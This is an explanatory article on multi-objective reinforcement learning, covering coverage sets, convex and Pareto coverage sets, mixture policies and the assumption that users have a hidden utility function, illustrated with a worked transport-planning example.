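# Coverage sets in multi-objective reinforcement learning and the assumption that the user has a hidden scalar utility

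## Why would a learning system return several policies instead of one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Most work in the field uses one reward per step and produces one policy.

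Multi-objective reinforcement learning is for users who want more than one thing. At each step, the agent receives a separate reward for each objective, and training often produces several policies. Researchers call a collection of policies a coverage set if it contains a best policy for every way the user might value the objectives. Someone then has to choose one, since an agent can follow only one policy at a time.

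### Rewards, policies and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability of reaching each state after taking a given action in a given state, and a reward for each step. For a dam operator, the state might be the water level and the time of year, and the action might be how far to open the gates. "Markov" means that the current state includes everything from the past that affects what happens next.

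A policy that earns rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on has a total reward of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Chance affects this total, so the policy's value is defined as the total's expected value. With one reward per step, the value is a single number, so for any two policies that start from the same point, either one has the higher value or they are equal. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, recall a classical theorem that such problems always have at least one optimal policy, and that one of the optimal policies takes the same action whenever it meets the same state. All optimal policies have the same value, so a user who gets any one of them loses nothing as measured by the reward.

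A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) differs from an MDP only in the reward, which is a list of numbers with one entry per objective. The value of a policy is therefore also a list, called the value vector, and policies cannot always be ranked from best to worst. One policy may have a higher value than another on the first objective but a lower value on the second, and the MOMDP includes no rule for deciding which is better.

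### Five policies for a transport planner

Suppose a planner wants to improve a region's public transport with new lines that save commuters time and leave the landscape intact. A learning system has found five policies and estimated a value vector for each, with one number per objective, where higher is better.

| Policy | Commuter time saved | Landscape preserved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
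| C | 4 | 7 |
| D | 0 | 10 |
| E | 3 | 6 |

A planner who wants to save more time and preserve more landscape can eliminate E without considering which matters more. B saves more time than E (7 against 3) and preserves just as much landscape (6 each), while C is better than E on both objectives. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so B and C both dominate E.

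None of the remaining four can be eliminated. From A to D, the time saved falls and the landscape score rises at every step, so each option beats every other on one objective and loses on the other. Adding the two scores would not help, because a point of landscape and a point of commuter time have no common unit until somebody supplies one.

A utility function lets us rank policies by turning each value vector into one number. Much of the literature calls it a scalarization function, because a single number is a scalar. The simplest kind, a linear function, multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. With a weight of w on commuter time and 1 − w on landscape, a policy with values (V₁, V₂) has a utility of wV₁ + (1 − w)V₂. The best policy depends on the weight, even though the value vectors stay the same. At w = 0.8, policy A has the highest utility, 8, followed by B with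 6.8. At w = 0.5, B is highest with 6.5, and at w = 0.2, D is highest with 8.

The planner's view of two policies is separate from what the table shows about them. Logicians usually start from weak preference, which means finding one option at least as good as another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard definitions of strict preference and indifference in terms of it. A person strictly prefers A to B if they find A at least as good as B but do not find B at least as good as A. They are indifferent if they find each at least as good as the other. If they find neither at least as good as the other, the two options are incomparable for them.

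Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse because neither gives a reason to choose one option over the other. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates indifference with a person who would be equally satisfied with an apple or a banana. That person has compared the two and judged them equal. When two options are incomparable, the person has made no such judgement, and the paper cites the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of virtues such as justice and mercy as an example. If neither A nor B dominates the other, the planner may still firmly prefer B, be indifferent, or find the two incomparable.

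### The view that one score is enough

Many researchers doubt that multiple objectives call for special methods. The best-known statement of this view is the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, put forward in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number the agent receives. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued similarly in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that one reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives. On this view, the transport planner's problem is real, but the planner should solve it before learning starts, by deciding what landscape is worth and including that value in the reward.

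Roijers and colleagues break that advice into two steps. The designer first specifies a utility function, then builds an ordinary MDP, with rewards that add up over time, in which the value of every policy equals its utility in the original problem. If both steps are always possible, someone can accept the reward hypothesis and still agree that problems have several objectives. Researchers who work on MOMDPs therefore need to show that at least one step is sometimes impossible, infeasible or undesirable, and Roijers and colleagues complain that they rarely, if ever, say so explicitly. In *Multi-Objective Planning under Uncertainty*, a set of tutorial slides, Whiteson and Roijers (2016) call the observation that real problems have several objectives the "weak argument". They consider it necessary but insufficient, because anybody can answer it by asking why one should not just scalarize.

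How much does the hypothesis ask of a goal? Bowling and colleagues worked out an exact answer. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories of what happens, including gambles between histories, and prove that a reward function with a suitable discount can reproduce those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms (the reward may depend only on the latest step):

- Completeness: of any two options, at least one is as good as the other.
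- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, a gamble between A and some third option C is at least as good as the same gamble with B in place of A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed discount for that step.

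The first axiom excludes incomparability. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) concludes that a reward function can therefore express only goals without incomparable options. The paper does not argue that researchers should abandon reward functions, only that they should understand this limitation when they use them.

Independence can also fail for an ordinary kind of goal. Suppose the planner wants to save as much commuter time as possible, on condition that the expected landscape score is at least 5. Policy A, at (10, 0), breaks the condition. An even gamble between A and D averages (5, 5) and meets it, so the planner prefers the gamble to A. If each option is then mixed half and half with D, the gamble becomes (2.5, 7.5) and A becomes (5, 5). Both now meet the condition, but the second saves more time, so the planner's preference reverses. Bowling and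 colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that goals with such constraints do not always fit the axioms. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate go further and claim to prove mathematically that no single reward of the usual kind can express certain multi-objective tasks.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that a preference that reverses like this is irrational and that nobody should want an agent to serve it. Bowling and colleagues leave that open, since they state the conditions under which the hypothesis holds without affirming or refuting it. Most of the argument for returning several policies does not depend on the answer, because it concerns users who might satisfy all five axioms.

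### Three scenarios

Roijers and colleagues describe three situations in which scalarizing first goes wrong. They differ in what the obstacle is, who picks the policy, and when.

In the *unknown weights* scenario, the weights become known only after planning. For example, a public transport system may have to keep down both travel times and pollution. Both convert into money, since economists can work out the cost of lost working time and the operator has to buy pollution credits at the market price. But that price changes all the time, so the operator can't scalarize until the price is known, at which point doing so is trivial. The operator could compute a fresh plan for each day's price, but for a complex network that may take too long. Instead, the system computes in advance a set that contains an optimal policy for every possible price. This takes more computation than finding a single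 policy, but the system does it only once and can do it when there is computing power to spare. Just before execution, the system uses the current price to calculate the utility of each policy in the set and runs the one with the highest, which requires no human judgement. If the transport planner's weight were a price of this sort and w fell from 0.8 to 0.5 overnight, the system would switch from A to B in the morning without any new planning.

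The *decision support* scenario is harder, because the weights may never arrive. Perhaps the economists cannot put an accurate figure on lost working time after all. Perhaps a new train line would make the system more efficient but block a beautiful view, and the designer cannot say how much beauty is lost. Or the designer is a committee or a legislature whose members want different things. Here scalarizing is infeasible from beginning to end. The system returns its set, the users look through it after planning has finished, and they choose a policy for reasons they need not put into numbers. (Roijers and colleagues assume that the choice still applies a utility function, if only implicitly, in the user's head.)

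Roijers and colleagues acknowledge an obvious objection to this scenario, which is that one can nearly always find some number. The view, for example, could be priced by how far house prices fall in the neighbourhoods that lose it. They accept that this is possible in principle, but answer that it makes people express their preferences in an inconvenient and unnatural way. Setting a weight means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing between real alternatives. The planner may find it harder to say how many points of commuter time a point of landscape is worth than to choose between B, which saves 7 and preserves 6, and D, which saves nothing and preserves 10. For evidence they rely on decision analysis, where the standard procedure is to present the alternatives before asking about preferences, and they report no experiment of their own. The claim is plausible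 for a handful of policies and two objectives, but less so for a set of hundreds, which nobody can take in at a glance.

A planner who cannot state weights might still be able to answer questions. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) adds an *interactive* version of decision support, in which the agent asks the user to rank candidate solutions during learning. The agent uses the rankings to narrow down the user's utility function and ends with one policy. A user without stated weights may therefore not need a full set of policies if they are available while the system is learning.

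In the *known weights* scenario, the user has settled on a utility function before planning begins. If the function is linear, the designer can apply the weights to each reward and solve an ordinary MDP. Whiteson and Roijers note that this is the only case in their classification that needs no multi-objective method. If the function is not linear, the right action can depend on what the agent has already earned, even when its situation is otherwise the same. Suppose the user wants the smaller of two totals to be as large as possible. Roijers and colleagues imagine an agent that can choose between a reward of (4, 4) and a reward of (0, 5). If it has collected (5, 0) so far, the first choice brings it to (9, 4) and the second to (5, 5), so the second is better. If it has collected (3, 3), the first choice brings it to (7, 7) and the second to (3, 8), so the first is better.

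Standard algorithms cannot handle this because they rely on utility adding up step by step. The designer can restore the additive form by including the rewards received so far in the state, but the number of states may then grow until the problem is intractable, so scalarizing first is possible but may be undesirable. The known weights scenario can therefore call for special methods, but the system still returns only one policy, because the user made the choice before planning by fixing the utility function. The case for returning a set has to come from the other two scenarios, or from the practical experience of people who try to do without one.

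### The trouble with tuning one reward

Hayes and colleagues describe how designers usually handle several objectives. For a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, the designer might give the agent a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for the power produced in each time step, and a negative reward for each step in which farmers get too little water. The designer trains the agent, looks at what it does, then adjusts the numbers and retrains it until its behaviour is acceptable.

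One complaint about this routine is that the designer tries only a few settings of the numbers, each of which is a different utility function. The first setting that gives acceptable behaviour may be far from the best available, and the designer has no way to tell. Hayes and colleagues support this with two studies of the same machine, a wet clutch, in which a controller moves a piston so that the clutch engages quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used a single reward that covered both aims implicitly and got acceptable results. The later one examined the policies produced by several utility functions and found some that were better. This single comparison in one application shows that tuning can miss better policies, but not how often or by how much.

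Tuning also leaves the engineer to make a decision that belongs to a government. Setting the penalty for a flood means deciding how much flood risk the people on the shore should bear for the sake of electricity. The engineer also has to guess at the results, which may be far from proportional to the numbers in the reward. Doubling the reward for power, for example, does not necessarily double the power. With a set of policies and their value vectors, the people responsible can compare the expected results of each policy before choosing one. Giving them that choice is probably the strongest practical reason to return several policies, because it would still apply if the engineer's search were perfect.

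Keeping separate values for each objective also makes it easier to explain a decision afterwards. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase and its owner asks why it did not swerve. An agent with a single value function can report that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451, which explains little. An agent with separate values could report that swerving would have almost eliminated the chance of hitting the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. This gives the owner something specific to dispute. The robot may have overestimated the risk to the dog, which is a prediction error. If the estimate was right, the owner may still think that a small risk of a harmless bump was worth taking to save the vase, in which case the fault lies in the utility function. This is a good argument for keeping the objectives separate, but a weaker one for returning a set of policies,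 since a system that returns one policy could also keep separate values for it.

Some preferences also cannot be expressed as an additive reward, whatever numbers are chosen. One example is the user who cares about the smaller of two totals. Hayes and colleagues add the designer who wants a fair outcome for several participants, and moral decisions, where many people may find it unacceptable to combine ethical and economic considerations in a single sum. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) make the mathematical part of this argument in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a direct reply to Silver and colleagues. A single reward can represent a weighted sum of objectives, but there are some trade-offs that no choice of weights will make the agent prefer. If the user's favourite is one of those, tuning the weights will not find it.

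Lastly, people change their minds. An agent that has learned from a single reward has no information about the separate objectives behind it, so it needs retraining whenever priorities shift and performs below its best until the retraining is complete. Vamplew and colleagues stress that an agent with separate rewards can learn about policies for other goals while following the one that suits its current goal, so it can switch almost at once. Hayes and colleagues give the example of military purchasing, where a submarine may take more than ten years to build and the government and its priorities may change in the meantime. They add that switching policies in this case has its own costs, such as cancelling orders and retraining personnel.

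A precomputed set of policies helps only when the user changes how much they care about objectives already in the model. Hayes and colleagues describe a city that treats pollution as a single objective in its traffic control. After computing its policies, the city sees on a map that pollution is relatively high around a school. The remedy is to split the objective in two, one for the whole city and one for sensitive places such as schools and hospitals. The existing policies have no scores on the new objective, so the system may have to learn a new set.

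## What is a coverage set, and which policies belong in it?

A system that prepares policies in advance needs a rule for which ones to keep. In the transport example, the planner could drop E because B and C both dominate it. Whether the planner could also drop any of the other four depends on which utility functions the planner might have and whether the planner would accept a policy that involves chance.

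### The undominated set and the coverage set

Let Π be the set of all policies the user would allow, and let V(π) be the value vector of a policy π. The definitions start from a class of utility functions, such as all the linear ones. A policy belongs to the undominated set, written U(Π), if it is optimal for at least one function u in the class:

U(Π) = {π ∈ Π : for some u, u(V(π)) ≥ u(V(π′)) for all π′ ∈ Π}

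A coverage set is a subset of U(Π) that contains an optimal policy for every function in the class. In symbols, S ⊆ U(Π) is a coverage set if

for every u there is a π ∈ S such that u(V(π)) ≥ u(V(π′)) for all π′ ∈ Π.

Roijers and colleagues state these definitions for a single type of function whose weights vary, and Hayes and colleagues restate them for utility functions in general. "Undominated" here means undominated for the class of utility functions being considered, which can be a stricter condition than being Pareto-undominated.

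A given class of functions has only one undominated set, because each policy is tested separately and belongs if some function in the class makes it optimal. A coverage set is tested as a whole, and several different sets can pass. Suppose the planner's system finds a second network of lines that, like B, scores (7, 6). This network is optimal whenever B is, so the undominated set contains both or neither. A coverage set needs only one of them, and either gives the planner the same utility.

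### Linear utility functions

If the class consists of all linear utility functions, the literature calls the undominated set the convex hull, or CH. With two objectives and a weight w between 0 and 1, the definition becomes

CH(Π) = {π ∈ Π : for some w, wV₁(π) + (1 − w)V₂(π) ≥ wV₁(π′) + (1 − w)V₂(π′) for all π′ ∈ Π}.

With more objectives, each has its own weight, and the weights still add up to 1. A convex coverage set (CCS) is a subset of the convex hull that contains an optimal policy for every choice of weights. To find one for the planner, we can write each policy's utility as a function of w, the weight on commuter time.

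| Policy | Value vector | Utility at weight w | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 10w | w is at least 2/3 |
| B | (7, 6) | 6 + w | w is between 4/11 and 2/3 |
| C | (4, 7) | 7 − 3w | never |
| D | (0, 10) | 10 − 10w | w is at most 4/11 |
| E | (3, 6) | 6 − 3w | never |

The boundaries are the weights at which two policies have equal utility. D and B tie when 10 − 10w = 6 + w, so w = 4/11, or about 0.36. B and A tie when 6 + w = 10w, so w = 2/3. The CCS is therefore {A, B, D}.

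C is missing even though no policy in the table dominates it. It has a higher utility than B only if w is below 1/4, and a higher utility than D only if w is above 3/7. No weight satisfies both conditions. C comes closest to having the highest utility at w = 4/11, where its utility is 5.91 and B and D both have 6.36.

A graph shows why no linear utility selects C. Suppose we plot commuter time on the horizontal axis and landscape on the vertical axis, and draw a straight line from D to B. At 4 points of time, the line is at a height of 7.71 and C is just below it at 7. For any fixed weight, the points with the same linear utility also form a straight line. If we slide that line outwards, it last touches the policies at a corner or along an edge of the outer boundary. C is behind the edge from D to B, so the line always passes C before it last touches a policy.

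Roijers and colleagues point out that "convex hull" has a narrower meaning here than in geometry. In geometry, E is a corner of the hull of these five points because it sticks out on the lower left. In the multi-objective literature, the hull includes only the part of the boundary that is optimal for some weights.

The convex hull can also contain policies that a CCS does not need. Suppose there is another policy at (3.5, 8), halfway between B and D. Its utility is 8 − 4.5w, which equals the utility of B and D at w = 4/11 and is below the maximum at every other weight. The policy belongs in the convex hull because it is optimal at w = 4/11, but {A, B, D} already covers that weight.

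### Nonlinear utility functions

A user may want a policy like C for good reasons. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mine owner choosing among three sites. Two yield one mineral each, and the third yields both in smaller amounts. The owner may prefer the third because it gives something to clients with different interests, even if it would not be the most valuable site at any mineral prices. An owner with that preference has a nonlinear utility function.

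Suppose our planner has promised commuters a saving of 4 points, cares a great deal about reaching that target, and cares very little about any time saved beyond it. One utility function that fits is

u = 10 min(V₁, 4) + V₂ + 0.01V₁,

where min(V₁, 4) is the smaller of the time saved and 4. The last term is tiny, but it ensures that more time is always slightly better, even past the target. A scores 40.1, B 46.07, C 47.04, D 10 and E 36.03. C is the best of the five, and a planner with this function who received only {A, B, D} would have to settle for B.

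The function is strictly increasing, which means that utility rises whenever one objective improves and none gets worse. Roijers and colleagues consider this a minimal requirement and find it hard to think of a sensible utility function that violates it. If strict increase is all we know about the user's function, we can discard only the policies that another policy Pareto-dominates. What remains is the Pareto front, or PF:

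PF(Π) = {π ∈ Π : no π′ ∈ Π Pareto-dominates π}

A dominated policy is never optimal for a strictly increasing function, because the policy that dominates it has higher utility. Every policy on the front is optimal for some strictly increasing function, so discarding any value vector on the front would be unsafe. A Pareto coverage set (PCS) is a subset of the front that contains, for every policy in Π, one that dominates it or has the same value vector. For the planner, the PCS is {A, B, C, D}.

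The two kinds of coverage set are easy to mix up. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, review several algorithms that can only find a CCS, although their designers use the two names interchangeably. A user who might have the planner's target in mind should therefore check which set an algorithm returns.

The undominated set grows when we assume less about the user. If we require only that utility never falls when an objective improves, we allow a function that gives every policy a utility of 0. Every policy is optimal under that function, so even E enters the undominated set. A PCS is still a coverage set, because a dominated policy never has higher utility than the policy that dominates it. If we drop the requirement altogether, we cannot rule out any policy without knowing more about the user.

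Stronger assumptions shrink the set. Roijers and colleagues describe one called fairness between objectives, which says that if the total stays the same, a smaller gap between two objectives gives a higher utility. For the planner, this leaves only B. C, for example, is at (4, 7). The point (6, 5) has the same total of 11 and a smaller gap, so it is better than C, and B, at (7, 6), is better than (6, 5) on both objectives. The same reasoning eliminates A and D. But the assumption is strong, since it makes sense only if a point of time and a point of landscape are already comparable.

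Tolerating small losses also makes the set smaller. Roijers and colleagues describe an approximate front in which every possible policy has a stand-in that falls short of it by at most ε on any objective. With ε = 1, the planner could drop C, since B is 3 points better on time and only 1 point worse on landscape. The tolerance limits the loss on each objective, but the loss of utility can be much larger. If the planner had promised to preserve 7 points of landscape, that single point might matter more than anything else.

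### Choosing between policies at random

So far the planner has had to choose one of the five policies. Suppose the system may also pick a policy by lot, following B with probability 4/7 and D with probability 3/7. The average time saved is 4/7 × 7 + 3/7 × 0 = 4, and the average landscape score is 4/7 × 6 + 3/7 × 10 = 7.71. This dominates C, which also saves 4 but preserves only 7. The planner's utility, if calculated from these averages, rises from 47.04 to 47.75. (A planner who cares about how each single run turns out may not accept the averages, because any one run follows either B or D.)

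Roijers and colleagues call this a mixture policy and credit the idea to earlier work by Vamplew and others. The value vector of a mixture of two policies lies on the straight line between their value vectors, at a point determined by the probabilities. The mixture is worth having only if the two policies are neighbours on the outer boundary. For example, an even mixture of A and D averages (5, 5), which B dominates.

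Once the planner accepts mixtures, the Pareto front loses C and gains infinitely many mixtures of D with B and of B with A. A full PCS and the convex hull are now both infinite. The CCS can still be {A, B, D}, because each mixture is optimal at only one weight, where it ties with the two policies it combines. The planner can also construct the rest of the front from these three policies.

No other policy, even one that randomizes differently, can do better than every mixture. Such a policy would lie beyond the boundary from D through B to A, so some weights would give it a higher utility than all three. But for fixed weights the problem is an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize. A CCS contains a policy that is just as good for those weights, so no policy can lie beyond the boundary.

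### A taxonomy of solutions

Roijers and colleagues combined these results in a taxonomy that classifies multi-objective problems by whether the utility function is linear or merely increasing, whether the user wants one policy or several, and whether policies must be deterministic or may be stochastic, meaning that they can choose actions by chance. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a non-stationary one may also depend on the time or on earlier events.

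| Utility function | Chance allowed? | Solution if one policy is needed | Solution if several are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Yes or no | One deterministic stationary policy | A CCS of deterministic stationary policies |
| Increasing, perhaps nonlinear | No | One deterministic policy, perhaps non-stationary | A PCS of deterministic policies, including non-stationary ones |
| Increasing, perhaps nonlinear | Yes | One mixture of deterministic stationary policies | A CCS of deterministic stationary policies, which the system can mix |

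The table includes non-stationary policies because of a 1982 example by D. J. White. An agent that is always in the same state can choose between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing (1, 1) has a value of (10, 10). Neither of the other two constant policies dominates this, since each earns nothing on one objective. But alternating between (3, 0) and (0, 3), starting with (3, 0), has a value of about (15.8, 14.2), which is better on both. Alternating dominates always choosing (1, 1) for any discount factor above 0.5. The alternating policy is deterministic, but the agent has to remember which reward it chose last.

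Roijers and colleagues conclude from the taxonomy that a PCS is necessary only when the user needs several policies, may have a nonlinear utility function and rules out stochastic policies. In all other cases that call for several policies, a CCS is enough. They call this surprising because researchers usually treat the Pareto front as the solution to a multi-objective problem.

That one case is still important, because users sometimes have good reasons to rule out chance. For example, Roijers and colleagues say it may be unethical to decide a patient's treatment by tossing a coin. In other applications, randomness is harmless or even helpful. Deschamps and colleagues mention a fleet of self-driving cars, where choosing routes with some randomness keeps the cars from all crowding onto the same road.

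### When linear weights can reach the whole front

A mixture policy picks one policy at random at the start and then follows it. Most modern algorithms instead learn stationary stochastic policies, which give a probability for each action in each state and draw a new action at every step. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the value vectors of these policies form a convex set. The straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it, so there are no dents like the one that hides C, and every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some linear weights.

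Lu and colleagues present this result as correcting a belief held for more than a decade, that these sets have irregular shapes and that linear weights therefore miss part of the front. The result is less new than this suggests. They acknowledge that it also follows from older theory on constrained MDPs, and Roijers and colleagues had already cited a 1999 proof by Kazuyoshi Wakuta that a CCS is enough for increasing utility functions if the agent can randomize at every step.

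The older argument starts with how often the agent takes each action in each state. A policy's value vector is the sum of these frequencies, weighted by the rewards. For any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, some stationary policy produces it. In each state, that policy chooses each action with probability equal to the action's share of the state's total averaged frequency. So every point on the line segment between two value vectors is the value vector of some stationary policy.

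These probabilities usually differ from the proportions of the mixture. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) gives a formula for them when two deterministic policies differ in only one state. Suppose one policy spends 10% of its time in that state and the other spends 20%. To get halfway between their long-run results, the agent should take the first policy's action there with probability 1/3. A probability of 1/2 would give a result closer to the first policy's.

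The theorem by Lu and colleagues applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, an infinite horizon and discounted rewards. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, by Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), contains a similar result for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Luo and Pappas cover long-run averages, provided that under every stationary policy the agent ends up in a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. All three results depend on allowing stochastic policies. If the planner has to choose one of the original five with certainty, no linear weight will select C. The theorems do not cover problems with continuous states, such as the exact water level behind a dam.

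The objectives must also share transition probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers decision makers who are unsure which of several models of the world is correct, and treats the result under each model as a separate objective. In that setting, the book's theorem needs a further condition to guarantee that stationary policies can reach every point of the front.

Qiu and colleagues note that, with stochastic policies, strictly positive weights select exactly the Pareto-optimal policies, but weights of zero can also select dominated ones. In their example, two of five actions yield rewards of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). With all the weight on the first reward, these two actions tie, although (0.8, 0.7) dominates (0.8, 0.2).

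Lu and colleagues also show that the front depends on where we measure the values. We can compare policies by their values from one starting state, by their average values over several starting states, or by their values in all states at once. If the agent keeps returning to every state, the first two comparisons give the same set of Pareto-optimal policies. The third gives a larger set, because one policy dominates another only if it is at least as good in every state. In their two-state example, a policy is Pareto-optimal under the third comparison even though another policy beats it on both objectives from one of the states. The difference between the larger set and the other two disappears as the discount factor approaches 1.

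### Why having the front does not settle a nonlinear choice

Looking for the right linear weights can fail for a user with a nonlinear utility function, even though linear weights can reach every point of the front. The planner with the target of 4 points is an example. If mixtures are available, the best one for this planner is the mixture above, with B at 4/7 and D at 3/7. A smaller share of B misses the target, and a larger share gives up landscape for gains on time that hardly count.

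This mixture is optimal for a linear utility function with w = 4/11. But at that weight B, D and all their mixtures have the same linear utility, so an algorithm that maximizes the weighted sum may return any of them. The planner would get a utility of 47.75 from this mixture, 46.07 from B and 10 from D. The algorithm returns D if the weight is slightly below 4/11 and B if it is slightly above. The planner also couldn't find the weight 4/11 from their utility function alone, because it depends on the slope of the front between D and B.

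Lu and colleagues make the same point in general. Almost all weights lead to the corners of the front, even though almost all of its points lie between them. To fix this, they add a bonus for randomness to the reward, which rounds off the flat edges so that each weight selects a single point. A larger bonus moves the result further from the original problem.

Qiu and colleagues recommend a different utility function, the Chebyshev function (which they spell Tchebycheff). For each objective, it measures how far a policy falls short of the highest value any policy achieves, then multiplies that shortfall by a weight. The chosen policy is the one whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. (A small constant added to each shortfall makes no difference here.) The highest value in the example is 10 on both objectives, so C falls short by 6 and 3. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, its largest weighted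 shortfall is 2, compared with 2.67 for B and E, 3.33 for D and 6.67 for A, so this rule selects C from the original five. If mixtures are available, weights of 8/29 and 21/29 select only the planner's preferred mixture of B and D. The weights set how heavily each shortfall counts and are not an exchange rate between time and landscape. The planner, whose own utility function has another form, would still have to find them.

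A more direct approach is to construct the front and search it with the user's own utility function. Luo and Pappas prove, for long-run averages, that the optimum of a strictly increasing function is on the front and that a mixture of at most K deterministic policies can achieve it, where K is the number of objectives. With two objectives, the search runs along the straight edges between neighbouring corners. With three, the front can have flat faces, and the optimum may be in the middle of one. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) point out in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that a list of corners does not then readily give the whole front, because one must also work out which corners belong to the same face.

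## What does a coverage set assume about the user?

Searching the front with the user's utility function works only if the user has one. The planner with the target of 4 points had one because the example included a formula. Real users rarely provide a formula, but most of the literature assumes they have a utility function anyway.

### The utility-based premise and its rival

Roijers and colleagues state this assumption openly. Their "utility-based approach" assumes that somebody selects a policy, before the agent runs it, by using a utility function to reduce the policy's value vector to one number. The user may do this without noticing, while thinking the choice over, "but it nonetheless occurs". Roijers and colleagues infer that a set with an optimal policy for every possible setting of the weights solves the problem.

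Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, reach the same conclusion by working backwards from the user's choice. The user gets some utility from the value vector of the policy the agent follows, so the policy with the highest utility must be available when the user chooses. Since the algorithm doesn't know the utility function while it is learning, it has to return a set with an optimal policy for every function the user might have.

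The alternative, which Roijers and colleagues call the axiomatic approach, takes the Pareto front as the solution. Dominance alone defines the front, so this approach needs no utility function. They object that it fixes the answer before considering what the user needs. If the planner must choose one of the five policies and has a linear utility function, C is useless, but the axiomatic approach still returns it.

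The two approaches often return the same policies. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, notes that dominance and strictly increasing utility functions define the same front. For such functions, the approaches differ only in why they return that front, and only the utility-based approach justifies it by referring to the user's hidden utility function.

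### Unknown weights and missing weights

The phrase "unknown weights" can mean either that the user has a particular utility function that the system doesn't know, or that there is no fact about which utility function is the user's.

The price of pollution credits is a clear case of the first, because tomorrow's price will be a definite number and the operator only has to wait for it. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that is harder to classify. A mining company can carry on as usual or commit most of its workforce to a risky exploratory dig, which might leave it unable to meet its contracts. Its utility is the value of what it mines, minus a penalty p and an estimated reputational cost h if it breaks those contracts. The system learns a policy for each value of h, and the managers choose among them. If h stands for lost sales, it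 has a correct value, even if nobody can know it in time. If the managers also care about the company's reputation for its own sake, h depends partly on how much money they would give up to protect it, which they may never have decided.

Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of a patient with a serious illness who wants a high chance of a cure and few side effects. They say it is very difficult for the patient to articulate an exact utility function that covers all the hypothetical trade-offs. That wording suggests that the patient has such a function but can't put it into words. But an observer would see the same difficulty if the patient had firm views about some trade-offs and none about the rest.

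A group can lack a weight even when its members hide nothing. Suppose the three members of a planning committee announce their weights on commuter time, which are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Their favourite policies are A, B and D, respectively. The committee itself has no weight until it adopts a rule for combining theirs. Averaging gives 0.5 and selects B, while letting the first member decide selects A. Learning more about the members won't show which rule is the committee's own.

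Whether the planner has a hidden weight affects what counts as a mistake. If the weight is 0.3, D is the best policy, and a planner who picks B has made an error that better questions might have prevented. We can also ask how likely the weight is to be below 4/11. If the planner has no weight, there is no such probability to estimate, and picking B can't be a mistake in this sense.

### Where the premise enters

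A coverage set is defined in terms of utility functions and policies, so the definition doesn't imply that the user has a utility function, or one of any particular form. {A, B, D} is a coverage set for linear functions whether the planner has a linear utility function, a nonlinear one or none, and even if there is no planner.

The user comes in when researchers claim that the set solves the user's problem. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

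1. For every utility function in the class, the set contains an optimal policy.
2. The user's utility function is in the class.
3. Therefore, the set contains a policy that is optimal for the user.

An algorithm can establish the first premise, at least approximately. The second is about the user, and it says that the user has a utility function and that the function is of the right kind. The planner who promised commuters 4 points has a utility function, but not one of the right kind, and {A, B, D} leaves out C, that planner's best policy among the original five. If the user has no utility function, the conclusion has nothing to refer to, because no such function determines which policy is optimal for this user.

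The set may still be useful to such a user. Even a planner with no utility function has a good reason to reject E, because B dominates it. How much a set assumes about the user therefore depends on which policies it leaves out and on what its designers promise about the policies it keeps.

### From "more is better" to fixed exchange rates

The table compares three assumptions for a planner who must choose one of the original five policies.

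| Assumption about the planner | Policies to drop | What the remaining set guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| More of either objective is better if the other doesn't fall | E | It contains something better than each dropped policy |
| The planner has a strictly increasing utility function | E | It contains the planner's best policy |
| The planner has a linear utility function | C and E | It contains the planner's best policy |

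The first assumption is the weakest. The planner must prefer any policy to the ones it dominates, but may be unable to compare A with B. This assumption is weaker even than the minimal requirement that Roijers and colleagues place on utility functions, because the planner doesn't need a utility function.

The assumption that more is better can fail. Vamplew and colleagues discuss agents that should stop once they have enough, such as one that gathers a shared resource and harms others by taking more than it needs. They propose a utility function that peaks at a chosen amount and falls on either side of it. A designer could restore "more is better" by adding the others' welfare as an objective, but would first have to notice that it was missing.

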